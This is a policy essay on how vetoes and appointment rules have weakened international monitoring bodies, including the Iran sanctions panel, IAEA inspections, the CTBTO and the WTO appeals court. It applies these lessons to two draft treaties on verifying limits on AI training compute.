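On 17 September the Council voted on an American proposal to renew the panel's mandate for a year. The count was again eleven in favour, with Russia and China against and Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. This time the decision was substantive, so the two negative votes were vetoes and the proposal failed. The panel's mandate was due to end on 26 September. *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* (Nichols, 2026) reports that the Council had gone the whole year without a panel because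 members could not agree on whom to appoint.

The American deputy ambassador, Jennifer Locetta, said the experts would have exposed prohibited dealings between Iran and its partners. A VOA editorial giving the US government's view accuses Russia of buying short-range ballistic missiles from Iran and of supplying Iran with attack helicopters in January 2026. If that is true, Russia had much the same reason to stop this panel as it had to stop the one on North Korea. But Russia had denied for a year that the panel had any legal basis, so it would probably have vetoed the renewal anyway.

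The sanctions and the committee both remained in place after the vetoes. The committee has no fixed term, according to The Citizen's *UN faces contentious Iran nuclear vote ahead of General Assembly*, but in September 2026 it still had no agreed chair. The United States said it would stop trying to set up the panel and concentrate on getting a chair appointed and the sanctions list updated. France promised to study other ways of enforcing the sanctions. One possibility is a monitoring team outside the UN, like the one for North Korea, according to Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

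The drafters of the 2015 snapback rule could have prevented some of this. It restored the old resolutions exactly as they had applied before, including a panel that needed a new mandate every year and the committee's consensus to appoint its members. A veto could therefore still block the monitoring, even though it could not stop the sanctions from returning. An AI agreement that copied snapback would need to make the inspectors' return automatic too, with names agreed in advance and no annual vote.

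### What the inspectors can no longer verify

The IAEA's work does not depend on the sanctions panel, which would have investigated arms deals and trade. The agency tracks nuclear material, and it keeps its full legal authority to do so but lacks access.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) last estimated Iran's stockpile of uranium enriched to 60% at 440.9 kilograms, as of 13 June 2025, the day Israel's attack began. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, has said this could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran decided to build them, but that this did not mean Iran had one. On 1 September 2026 the agency reported that it could not establish the current amount, form or location of the material, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). News reports still sometimes present the old figure as current.

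Inspectors maintain what they call "continuity of knowledge" by measuring nuclear material, then using seals and cameras to confirm that nobody moves it between visits. If they lose track for a year, a new visit can show what material is there that day, but not what was removed in the meantime. They then have to reconstruct what happened from Iran's own records and any surviving physical evidence, and the longer the gap, the less they can establish.

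Iran has also kept inspectors out of a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which it told the agency about in 2025. On 13 November 2026 the agency reported that it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The plant is underground, and the agency does not know its exact location or whether it holds nuclear material, according to The National's *IAEA expresses concern over Iranian underground uranium-enrichment plant* (2026). The 2025 strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's other enrichment plants, so inspectors most need to visit this one.

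The war of 2026 made it harder for inspectors to return. The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February, and the fighting hit more nuclear facilities. A ceasefire began in April, and in June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum that left the nuclear programme for a later deal. By September they were exchanging strikes again. In the quarter before the board's November meeting, inspectors visited only the undamaged power plant at Bushehr, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026).

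On 9 September, the IAEA's board used its strongest measure and reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in twenty years. Twenty-three members voted in favour, eight abstained, and China, Russia and Niger voted against. One other member could not vote because it had not paid its dues. Russia and China would have blocked the decision on the Security Council, but they were outvoted on the board, where no member has a veto.

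The referral changed little because the Council had few penalties left to threaten. Russia and China could veto new sanctions, and snapback had already restored the old ones a year earlier. Iran's foreign ministry called the resolution "fundamentally irrelevant", according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026).

### Who is to blame for the lost access?

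Grossi told the Security Council in October that Iran was legally obliged to let inspectors in (Al-Monitor, *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access*, 2026). On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran's ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, replied that the four countries were blaming the victim and reversing cause and effect. *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), from Iran's state broadcaster Press TV, gives his side.

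Najafi has a point about how the gap began. Iran had already cut back the extra monitoring it accepted in 2015, but it shut inspectors out of the bombed sites only after the bombing. It also has reason to fear that anything it tells the agency about where its uranium is will reach the governments that attacked it, since the United States sits on the agency's board. But a state secretly building a bomb would withhold the same information, so without inspections nobody outside Iran can tell whether it is keeping the location secret to protect the uranium from attack or to build a weapon.

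The agency has tried to make it easier for inspectors to return. Its November report asked only for "incremental steps" towards access, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran has cited its security concerns and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme. The agency can do nothing about either, and it cannot promise Iran that a site open to inspectors will be safe from attack.

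Governments negotiating an AI agreement could likewise promise one another not to attack or sabotage any declared data centre. Such a promise might fail in a war, but without it a state has a good excuse for keeping its most important sites secret. Losing a year of inspections would also set back AI inspectors more than it has set back the IAEA. Iran's uranium still exists somewhere, and inspectors who found it could weigh it. In a year, an AI developer could train several generations of models, copy them elsewhere and delete the records.

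## Two bodies held back by the United States: nuclear test monitors and the trade appeals court

Russia and China did most of the blocking in the North Korean, Syrian and Iranian cases, but the United States, which would be one of the two main subjects of any AI monitoring, has also held back international bodies. It is one of nine states whose missing ratifications keep the 1996 ban on nuclear tests from taking effect, and since 2019 it has kept the World Trade Organization's appeals court closed. The test monitors have worked around the missing ratifications for thirty years, while the trade court's supporters have built only a partial replacement.

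### Why the test ban is not in force

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans every nuclear explosion, military or civilian. Diplomats negotiated it at the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, which works by consensus, and India refused to accept the text. Supporters then took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by vote, as Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) recounts.

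A bigger obstacle is that the treaty they adopted takes effect only after all 44 states listed in an annex have ratified it. These states took part in the 1996 talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. The requirement reassured each of them that it would not have to give up testing while a rival could still test, but it also lets any one of them hold up the treaty for everyone else.

Scoop's *Namibia To Host CTBTO's Integrated Field Exercise In 2026* reports that 187 states have signed the test ban treaty and 178 have ratified it, but nine of the 44 ratifications it needs to take effect are still missing. The United States, China, Egypt, Iran and Israel signed but never ratified. India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed. Tonga's ratification, which the European Union welcomed in August 2026, completed ratification in the Pacific region but brought the treaty no closer to taking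 effect, because Tonga is not one of those 44 states.

President Clinton signed the treaty on the day it opened, but the US Senate rejected it in October 1999 by 51 votes to 48. Opponents argued that small tests could escape detection and that the United States might need to test its own warheads again. Russia, which remains a signatory, ratified the treaty in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in November 2023, saying it was only matching the American position.

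The drafters of an AI treaty would have good reason to require ratification by the United States and China, but much less reason to require it from another 42 states.

### A temporary body builds the network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty Organization (CTBTO) does not yet legally exist. The body in Vienna that uses its name is a Preparatory Commission, which the signatories set up in November 1996 to prepare for the treaty. Its mandate has no end date and continues as long as the treaty is not in force, so nobody has to renew it. Every signatory is a member, including those that have not ratified the treaty.

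The treaty requires its monitoring system to be working on the day the treaty takes effect, and on that basis the commission has built nearly all of it in advance. The plan calls for 337 facilities in 89 countries. They include 170 seismic stations, which measure shocks through the ground, 11 stations that detect sound in the oceans, 60 that detect very low-frequency sound in the air, and 80 that sample the air for radioactive particles and gases. Sixteen laboratories check the samples. By the end of 2025, the commission had certified 293 stations and 14 laboratories, according to CTBTO's *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

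The stations send their readings in near real time to Vienna, where analysts process them. The commission then passes the raw data and the analysis to the signatories, about 36 gigabytes a day in 2025. A government with its own specialists can repeat the analysis. No committee has to approve a detection before it is shared, so no single government can suppress one the way a government on the North Korea sanctions committee could suppress a panel report.

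A government can still switch off the stations on its own territory. In August 2019, after a deadly explosion at a Russian naval test range on the White Sea, four Russian radiation-monitoring stations stopped sending data. Russia pointed out that sending data is voluntary until the treaty takes effect. Stations in other countries kept working. Such stations limit what a host can hide, but they offer less protection when the evidence is faint and the nearest sensors belong to the suspected country.

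### North Korea's test of February 2013

The network has detected all six of North Korea's declared nuclear tests, according to the CTBTO's *International Monitoring System Map*. The third, on 12 February 2013, shows what the different sensors contribute.

Ninety-four seismic stations and two infrasound stations detected the explosion, which had a magnitude of about 4.9. Computers used the times at which the shock reached each station to trace it to North Korea's known test site. The commission sent governments the first estimates in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test.

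The shape of the seismic waves can distinguish an explosion from an earthquake, but a large enough pile of conventional explosives would produce much the same signal as a nuclear test. A nuclear explosion also creates radioactive xenon, a gas that does not react with the surrounding rock and can seep out through cracks. Detecting it can settle whether the explosion was nuclear. The network found none for almost two months.

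Then, in early April, a station at Takasaki in Japan, about 1,000 kilometres from the test site, detected two of them, xenon-133 and xenon-131m. A station at Ussuriysk in Russia found smaller amounts. Half of the xenon-133 decays in a little over five days, while half of the xenon-131m takes about twelve, so the ratio between them can be used to estimate when they were produced. The measured ratio pointed to a nuclear reaction more than 50 days earlier, and the test had taken place 55 days earlier. Analysts also ran weather models backwards and found that the gas could have come from the test site.

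This was a fairly easy case because North Korea had announced the test, and the Security Council had imposed new sanctions a month before the network detected the xenon. The network found none after the previous test, in 2009, but nobody seriously doubted that test either.

Small, undeclared tests are harder to identify. In February 2026 a senior American official accused China of conducting a secret nuclear explosion on 22 June 2020. Robert Floyd, who heads the commission, said the network had not detected anything consistent with a nuclear test explosion at that time. This does not rule out a test, because a very small one could fall below what the network can reliably identify. But governments everywhere had the same readings, so they did not have to rely on either country's account.

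### What cannot start yet

Inspectors would usually resolve a doubtful signal by visiting the place it came from, but on-site inspections cannot begin until the treaty is in force. The same is true of the treaty's formal procedure for asking a suspected state to explain itself, which CTBTO (2025) lists as another part of the planned verification system.

Even then, an inspection under the test ban would need 30 votes from the 51-member Executive Council within four days of the request, so it would be blocked if 22 members voted no or abstained. Inspections are easier to get under the Chemical Weapons Convention, where a challenge inspection goes ahead unless the council votes to stop it.

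The commission is preparing anyway by training inspectors and developing their equipment. It chose Namibia to host a full field exercise in 2026, the commission's first since 2014. For now, the inspectors have no right to enter a test site unless the country invites them.

The commission also reports where and when an event happened and what the sensors recorded, but leaves each state to decide whether to call it a nuclear test. This probably helps the commission survive, because an offended government has no official verdict to attack.

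### Unpaid bills and continued cooperation

The United States has obstructed the commission mainly by failing to pay. The Washington Times (2007) reported that the country had lost its vote in the commission that May over \$38 million in unpaid contributions. The United States was then responsible for nearly a quarter of the annual budget, and the commission warned that it could not finish the network without the money.

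Payments have become a problem again. By the end of 2025 the commission had collected about 84% of that year's contributions, compared with roughly 94% a year earlier. Its annual report does not list which states owe money. If the American share is still close to a quarter, the United States must have paid at least part of it, because less than a fifth of the total was missing. Members froze the 2026 budget at the previous year's level, about \$139 million, although many stations need new equipment. In August 2026 the European Union urged states in arrears to pay "without further delay", according to The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026).

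Technical cooperation has held up better than one would expect from the politics. In 2025, two years after Russia withdrew its ratification, the commission trained Russian station operators at Dubna and worked on replacing equipment at several Russian stations. It also certified a new station in China. The United States supplied software and hosted upgrades on Guam and Wake Island.

The ban itself looks less secure. In late 2025 President Trump said he had ordered the Pentagon to resume nuclear testing, and President Putin asked officials for proposals on preparing Russian tests. Floyd said that a test by either country would start a "spiral" that might never stop (Lederer, 2026, *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning*). The network would almost certainly detect a full-scale test but could not prevent one.

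### Rulings that a loser could not block

The World Trade Organization (WTO) judges whether governments keep their trade commitments. It does not have to find hidden activity, because governments publish their tariffs. It is relevant to AI because its founders removed the losing government's power to veto a ruling, and the United States later held back its appeals court.

Under the earlier trade agreement, from the 1940s, a panel's ruling took effect only if every member agreed to adopt it, so the losing government could block it. The WTO's founders reversed this rule in 1995. Members now adopt a ruling unless all of them, including the winner, agree to reject it. The winner has no reason to do that, so adoption is practically automatic.

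Because rulings were adopted automatically, legal mistakes became more serious, and the founders added an Appellate Body to correct them. It had seven members with four-year terms, and three of them heard each appeal. But appointing or reappointing a member still required the consensus of the whole WTO, so any government could block an appointment even though it could no longer block a ruling.

### How the court lost its judges

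*The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement* (Okim and Akpamgbo, 2025) traces American blocking to 2011, when the Obama administration declined to support a second term for the American member, Jennifer Hillman. In 2016 it blocked the reappointment of the South Korean member, Seung Wha Chang, because it objected to rulings he had taken part in. From 2017 the first Trump administration refused every appointment. The remaining members' terms ran out until, on 10 December 2019, too few were left to hear a new appeal.

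The United States argues that the judges exceeded their powers. Japan's trade ministry, METI, sets out five complaints:

- the judges missed the 90-day deadline for deciding appeals
- they let members finish cases after their terms had ended
- they gave opinions on questions that a dispute did not raise
- they reviewed how panels had read a country's domestic law
- they treated their earlier rulings as precedent

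The United States also has a more general complaint about the adoption rule. Kluwer Arbitration Blog's *Arbitration in the WTO* (2020) summarises the argument that, because members adopt rulings almost automatically, nothing stops the judges from inventing obligations that governments never accepted.

Some of these complaints are fair. The judges did miss their deadlines, and a government that dislikes how a national court reads a law can change the law, whereas almost every member must consent to change a WTO agreement. But the American response was disproportionate. In late 2019 other members negotiated principles that addressed most of the complaints, and the United States rejected them. The United States also often lost cases over its anti-dumping duties, which it levies on goods it considers unfairly cheap, so its objections to the judges matched its commercial interests.

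A change of president did not reopen the court. *MC14*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the Biden administration supported the WTO in general but appealed rulings it disliked to the empty court, or ignored them. On 24 November 2026, Colombia asked on behalf of 132 members to start filling the vacancies. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again, citing 56 examples of overreach between 2000 and 2019, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026).

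WTO members cannot adopt a panel's ruling while an appeal is pending. A government that loses can therefore appeal to a court with no judges, and the ruling never takes effect. Trade lawyers call this an appeal "into the void". It restores the veto that losing governments had until the WTO's founders removed it in 1995.

At the same November meeting, Brazil asked for a panel to rule on American duties of 25% and 12.5% on its goods. The United States objected, but under WTO rules an objection can delay the panel only until Brazil asks again. If Brazil then wins, the United States can block the ruling by appealing to the trade appeals court, which cannot hear the case.

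### The interim appeal arrangement

Other members built a substitute without American consent. WTO rules let governments settle a dispute by arbitration if both sides agree. In March 2020, sixteen members, including China and the European Union, announced that they would use this rule to hear appeals among themselves. The Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA) took effect on 30 April 2020, according to the European Commission's *Interim appeal arrangement for WTO disputes becomes effective* (2020). Three arbitrators from a standing pool of ten hear each appeal. Pauwelyn (2023) explains in *The WTO's Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA)* that the parties agree beforehand to accept the award, so the wider membership does not need to adopt it.

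Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the arrangement to 62 WTO members and 60.4% of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The 62 members include the EU and each of its 27 states. Japan, Britain, Canada and Brazil also belong, but the United States and India do not.

The arrangement had produced only two awards by September 2025, both in cases the EU brought. One concerned Colombian duties on frozen fries. The other concerned Chinese court orders that stopped patent owners from suing in other countries, and the arbitrators decided largely in the EU's favour. China had helped create the arrangement, so its loss is better evidence of the arrangement's independence than rulings against small states would be. A binding award may not end a dispute, however. IELP Blog's *Some MPIA Updates* (2025) reports that a panel was still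 examining whether Colombia had complied with the fries award.

Two awards in more than five years is a small number, but it may understate the effect of a working court. Some governments may have settled or accepted a panel's ruling because they knew an appeal would lead to a binding result, though nobody can count those cases.

The substitute also kept the rule that appointments need consensus, which had let Washington disable the original court. In June 2025, its members agreed to replace four of the ten arbitrators and reappoint another who was up for replacement, according to IELP Blog's *MPIA Update* (2025). They could agree because no member wanted to close the arrangement. A future member that did could object to every candidate, much as Washington did.

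Lari-Williams (2026), in *The WTO's Tale of Two Dispute Systems*, raises a separate concern that a working substitute may reduce the pressure on Washington to restore the court. That is possible, but 102 refusals suggest the pressure was achieving little. Sumana and Van den Bossche (2025), in *The MPIA and the Future of WTO Dispute Settlement*, expect the Appellate Body to remain closed for years and hope the interim arrangement will eventually serve the whole WTO. They also conclude that many of the reforms under discussion would weaken appeals.

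### Why the monitors kept working

The United States could keep the test ban from taking effect, but no regular vote gave it a chance to close the commission. Once a station was running, its data went to every signatory without further permission. The Appellate Body's rulings had much more legal force, but the court needed unanimous consent to fill a seat each time a judge's term ended. Because its rulings were adopted automatically, governments that could not block them may even have had more reason to block appointments. The snapback rule for Iran had a similar gap, since it protected the sanctions, but not the experts, from a veto.

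An AI body could avoid this problem by electing its senior staff by majority vote, or by keeping them in office until members agree on successors. The founding treaty would have to state either rule explicitly. The Appellate Body had given itself a rule that let departing members finish their cases, and the United States cited that rule as a grievance.

Better appointment rules may not fully explain the difference. The Appellate Body repeatedly ruled against the United States and threatened industries that the US government wanted to protect. The test monitors have never accused the United States of anything, and they give it data from countries where it could not easily place its own instruments. Their survival is weak evidence that the United States would tolerate a body that reported American violations.

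An AI body would also find it difficult to copy the commission's data sharing. An earthquake reading reveals few of the host country's secrets, so governments can let 187 states see it. Detailed records of a data centre's computations could expose a company's methods or a military project. The AI body would probably have to share much less with its members, so they would find it harder to check its findings themselves.

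## Draft AI treaties tested against a veto

In September 2026, leaders and ministers of 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider creating a body that would set AI standards and verify compliance with them. Germany, Canada, Australia and Spain signed the call. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not, as Stanciuc reported in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The call lacked signatures from four of the Security Council's five permanent members, including the United States and China, the two countries that an AI body would mainly inspect.

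Supporters often call the body they want an "IAEA for AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested the nuclear agency as a model, according to Lawfare. Brundage writes in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”* that one key ingredient is access, meaning the agency would know where the largest data centres are and could inspect them. He adds that the crisis over Iran shows such an agency could not prevent AI crises by itself. Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) quotes Vadim Kozyulin, of the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, who thinks such a body is unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control.

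Giving an AI body its own statute, as the IAEA has, would keep it outside the Security Council's control. *An IAEA for AI — and who pays for it* (cknoll, 2026), a personal open letter, recommends a separate statute for this reason. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines 24 of the agency's tools to see which might work for AI. But the statute would have to specify who decides when inspectors may use those tools, and that rule could bring the veto back.

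### Two drafts from one institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American research group, has published two draft treaties that handle the veto in opposite ways. MIRI wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, because it expects such a system to cause human extinction. One draft, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The other appeared in a November 2025 paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues).

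The two drafts have nearly the same technical rules. Both ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require governments to report runs above 10²² FLOP before they start. Both also require any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100 processors to be in a declared facility under continuous monitoring. Both drafts describe their numbers as guesses. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposed thresholds for regulating AI ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ FLOP.

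The book draft would create an International Superintelligence Agency organised much like the OPCW. Each party would have one vote in a conference, and a fifteen-member executive council would approve inspections. The permanent members of the Security Council would hold five council seats, and the conference would elect the other ten members for two-year terms. Most council decisions would need a simple majority, and no member could veto them.

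Scher and colleagues replace this with a council of two, the United States and China, which can admit other members later. The council makes new decisions only by consensus. A technical body does the daily work, and each council member can veto its decisions. The other parties have no vote. The council may invite some of them to its discussions, and they may recommend amendments, which the council can ignore.

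The book draft does keep a veto on amendments, since any party can block a change to the main text by voting against it. This prevents the great powers from rewriting the treaty by themselves, but it also lets one small state stop the others from fixing a fault in the voting rules. In the paper's version, the United States and China can amend the agreement for everyone.

### Money and the director-general

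The WTO's appeals court closed because one government refused to fill its seats, so it matters who appoints the head of an AI body. Both drafts give the director-general a four-year term, renewable once. In the book draft, appointing or dismissing the director-general takes two-thirds of the council, or ten votes if all fifteen members take part, so six members could keep the post empty.

Under the paper's rules, either the United States or China could by itself keep the office of director-general empty. Neither could dismiss a sitting director-general without the other, which gives the office some independence for four years. But a director-general who hoped for a second term would have to avoid offending either government. Neither draft keeps the old director-general in office until the council agrees on a successor.

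The drafts also differ on funding. In the book draft, all parties pay on a scale based on the UN's, and the conference adopts the budget. In the paper, only council members pay, and they have to agree on both the budget and their shares. If the United States and China split the cost evenly and one of them didn't pay, the technical body would lose half its income.

The paper's draft agreement has no end date, but either government could cripple the technical body by refusing to approve its next budget. Each budget vote would give a hostile member the same opportunity that the annual renewal of the North Korea panel gave Russia. The drafters could remove most of that risk with a rule that keeps the old budget in force until members agree on a new one.

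### A suspected training run

Suppose China suspects an American company of training a model with 5×10²⁴ FLOP, five times the limit, at a data centre in the United States. The countries' roles could be reversed. By Scher and colleagues' figures, OpenAI used about this much compute for gpt-oss-120B, one of its openly released models, so the project would not be unusual. Ten thousand H100 chips would finish the run in about six days at their full rated speed, or twelve days at half that speed. Sixteen H100s, the most that either treaty leaves unmonitored, would need about ten years.

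| Step | Book draft | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Members who must be present | Ten of fifteen | No number given, but both must agree |
| Votes needed to inspect | Eight | Two, including the American vote |
| Time allowed for opening the site | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Who approves the inspectors | The United States and China | The United States and China |
| Who can find a violation if the site stays closed | A council majority | Only both members together |

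If China asked the council for a challenge inspection under the book draft, the United States could vote on the request, since neither draft copies the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule excluding the accuser and the accused. But the American vote would count the same as any other, and to defeat the request Washington would have to persuade seven other members to oppose it or abstain. It would be easier to prevent a vote by staying away. If the United States and five others skipped the meeting, only nine members would be present, too few for a quorum.

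If the request passes, the United States has 24 hours to open the site. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave. The inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must both approve the inspectors. The agency is supposed to keep lists of approved names, which would help if every government had to accept its list in advance. But the draft sets no deadline for approval and does not say what happens if a government rejects everyone. The United States could accept the inspection and then argue about the inspectors until the run was over.

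Even 24 hours is long enough to stop a run and delete its records. The chips would be much harder to remove, and finding thousands of them at an undeclared site would prove a breach whatever they had been computing. At a declared site, the continuous monitoring should already have detected the run. Challenge inspections would therefore matter most for hidden data centres.

Under the paper's rules, the request fails if the United States refuses it. China would still have information, because the technical body must pass everything it receives to both governments unfiltered, and each government runs its own verification effort. China would also have inspectors at declared American sites. A run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP cannot begin until inspectors representing both countries have approved it in writing while physically present.

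Under the paper's consensus rule, a disagreement between the two governments stops a declared run from starting, but it also blocks the inspection of a suspected secret run. A developer that reports its plans therefore has to satisfy a rival government, while one that hides them can avoid inspection as long as its own government refuses consent.

### If the United States refuses access

A US refusal would break either treaty and lead to the dispute procedure. Under the book draft, a council majority could find a violation, require the United States to give up hardware and call for sanctions. Governments could then impose sanctions themselves, as they have over North Korea. Under the paper, a finding against the United States would need its own agreement. The paper also allows for chips that the council could disable remotely if it could not verify compliance, but the United States could block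 the council from disabling them.

After that, both drafts rely on "protective actions". Any party with credible evidence of a forbidden project may sabotage it with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre, without asking the council first. Except in an emergency, the party should first try milder steps such as trade sanctions or an appeal to the Security Council, where the United States has a veto. The other parties promise not to retaliate if the action is measured. The council reviews each action afterwards, but under the paper's consensus rule China could block a finding that its own attack was unjustified.

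Scher and colleagues argue that spelling this out makes the threat a better deterrent, and that rules about force may prevent its misuse. The threat might work against a small state, but it is much less credible between the United States and China, which both have nuclear weapons. Neither would be likely to keep a promise not to retaliate after an attack on its own territory, and the other would know that before attacking.

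The inspection articles in both drafts also require results to go to the executive council, but they do not require anyone to publish them. China could publish its own evidence, but other governments would have to rely on a rival's word. The drafters could add one sentence requiring that every party receive either the inspectors' report or a statement that the inspected state had refused entry.

### Would the great powers join without a veto?

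Scher and colleagues start from the fact that no AI agreement can work without the United States and China. They argue that powerful states will join only if an agreement suits their security and economic interests. The UN's founders gave the great powers a veto for much the same reason.

The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and the WTO without a veto over inspections or rulings, which is some evidence against the claim that great powers always insist on one. But it had few chemical weapons it wanted to keep, and it later disabled the WTO's appeals court. Nuclear weapons mattered more to the great powers, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty let them keep their arsenals. Governments that see AI as central to their military and economic strength would probably bargain as they did over nuclear weapons.

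Another argument for the paper's design is that two governments can change a rule faster than fifteen can, which matters because AI changes quickly. The paper estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continued for two years, a developer could achieve with 10²⁴ FLOP what takes nine times as much compute today, so someone would have to keep lowering the limit. Both drafts also ban much of the research behind this trend, but neither is written on the assumption that the ban would stop it completely.

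However, a small council acts quickly only when its members agree. Both drafts let the director-general lower the limit immediately in an emergency, for thirty days. A majority of the council could then keep the lower limit in place under the book draft, but under the paper, either the United States or China could let it lapse.

The paper mentions another advantage of the veto in its discussion of amendments. If loosening the rules takes consensus, a government under pressure from its own companies cannot loosen them alone. This kind of "reverse veto" kept sanctions on Iraq in place. The rule that protects the American data centre in the invented case would also stop the American government from loosening the 10²⁴ limit on its own.

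The veto would put everyone else at a large disadvantage. Other parties would have to move their chips into declared facilities, and American and Chinese inspectors could refuse to let a training run in Brazil or Germany begin. Brazil and Germany would have no vote on whether to inspect the United States or China. Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips, could join only through a special arrangement, like the one under which it accepts nuclear inspections.

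Excluded states may decide the bargain is not worth keeping. India refused to sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it considered discriminatory, and later tested nuclear weapons. To address this, the paper would let the council grow, but every new member would bring another veto. A council of ten that worked by consensus could be slower than the book draft's council of fifteen.

The two powers may also clash over an issue other than AI. The war in Ukraine ended inspections under New START, and a crisis over Taiwan could likewise end inspections under a two-member council. The book draft's council could keep voting in such a crisis, but it would still need American and Chinese cooperation to get inspectors on site.

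A narrower veto might satisfy most of the great powers' concerns. The United States and China could keep a veto over penalties, the use of force and any loosening of the limit, and each could still order inspections of the other. Both drafts cap challenge inspections at 20 a year in each country, so neither government could use them to harass the other indefinitely. The United States might refuse to sign a treaty that let Chinese inspectors into American data centres against its wishes, but it would gain the same right in China, where it has the most to learn.

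### What older treaties did

The United States has accepted this kind of exchange before. For thirteen years, starting late in the Cold War, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk while Soviet inspectors watched a plant in Utah. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari describe this arrangement and examine how common it was, using a database of arms control agreements at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre in Sweden. The database covers 99 treaty provisions for checking compliance, from 1959 to 2015.

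*Who Watches?*, by Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues, analysed the same data and found that the parties inspected each other in 58 of 61 bilateral mechanisms (95%). In treaties with more members, the parties inspected each other in 53% of mechanisms, while 26% used a body the treaty created and 21% used an existing organisation.

Such institutions account for only 21% of the mechanisms but nine of the thirteen that involve challenge inspections. They also use remote monitoring, such as cameras that send pictures back to headquarters, eight to nine times as often as states that inspect each other. Andersson Sundén and colleagues conclude that an AI treaty with many members needs its own inspectorate. Chennery and colleagues would begin with governments overseeing AI laboratories and build an inspectorate in the long term.

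These figures describe what negotiators wrote down, not which arrangements worked. The 99 mechanisms are not independent cases, because one treaty can supply many of them, and the two teams count the treaties differently, at 33 and 31. The main pattern may simply reflect what is practical, since it is feasible for two governments to send inspectors to each other but not for 190 to do so.

The data are more useful on national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, sensors and intelligence. All ten clauses in the database that forbid states to interfere with one another's technical means come from bilateral treaties, as do all seven bans on concealment. Andersson Sundén and colleagues say that a multilateral AI treaty with such protections would be novel. Both MIRI drafts give these protections to every party. But Scher and colleagues cite similar wording in the multilateral nuclear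 test ban treaty, so a clause may be missing from the database or classed differently. The protections would matter a great deal in the invented case, because China would depend on its own intelligence once the United States had vetoed the inspection.

### Inspections that start automatically

Andersson Sundén and colleagues would also let some inspections begin without a government's request. Their inspectorate would continuously collect data on electricity use, chip exports and cloud computing, along with readings that data centres provide voluntarily. An anomaly in the computing data would trigger a challenge inspection. They argue that governments don't request such inspections when a great power protects the suspect. That explains at most part of their reluctance, since they haven't requested challenge inspections of unprotected states either.

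Both MIRI drafts partly do this. Each sets up a division to analyse reports from governments and whistleblowers, and the council can consider an inspection based on that analysis even if no state has complained, but it still has to vote. In the invented case, a fully automatic trigger might respond to a sudden rise in power use at an American warehouse. Inspectors would set out without a vote, and China would not have to make an accusation or reveal its sources.

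Someone would have to decide how large a rise counts as suspicious. If the trigger is too sensitive, aluminium smelters and ordinary data centres will set it off, and the 20 inspections allowed each year will soon run out. A government with something to hide could cause false alarms to use them up. If the trigger is not sensitive enough, a developer can spread a run over several sites and stay below it at each one.

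Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the setting to later work. If a treaty added automatic triggers to the book draft, the technical staff would presumably propose a setting and a majority of the council would approve it. Under the paper's rules, the United States or China could veto any setting that might catch its own projects. Companies would also influence the setting, because they know best what normal activity in a data centre looks like.

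Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change every six to 24 months. Inspectors would therefore have to revise their methods continually, and an unhappy member could try to block each revision. The treaty could limit the damage by keeping the old trigger in force until members agreed on a new one. An outdated trigger would miss some violations, but without any trigger the treaty would again depend on someone making an accusation.

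Cutting off the data would be easier than changing the trigger. A company that volunteers data can stop at any time, as Russia's radiation stations did in 2019. The treaty would therefore have to treat an unexplained loss of data as an anomaly.

Members would also need a way to cancel an inspection that was plainly a mistake. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets three-quarters of its council do this, and the same rule would require twelve votes on the book draft's council. On a council of two, both members would have to agree to cancel, so the United States could not stop the inspection alone. American guards could still turn the inspectors away. The trigger would then lead to a public refusal, but the inspectors would not learn what was inside.

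### How a state could leave

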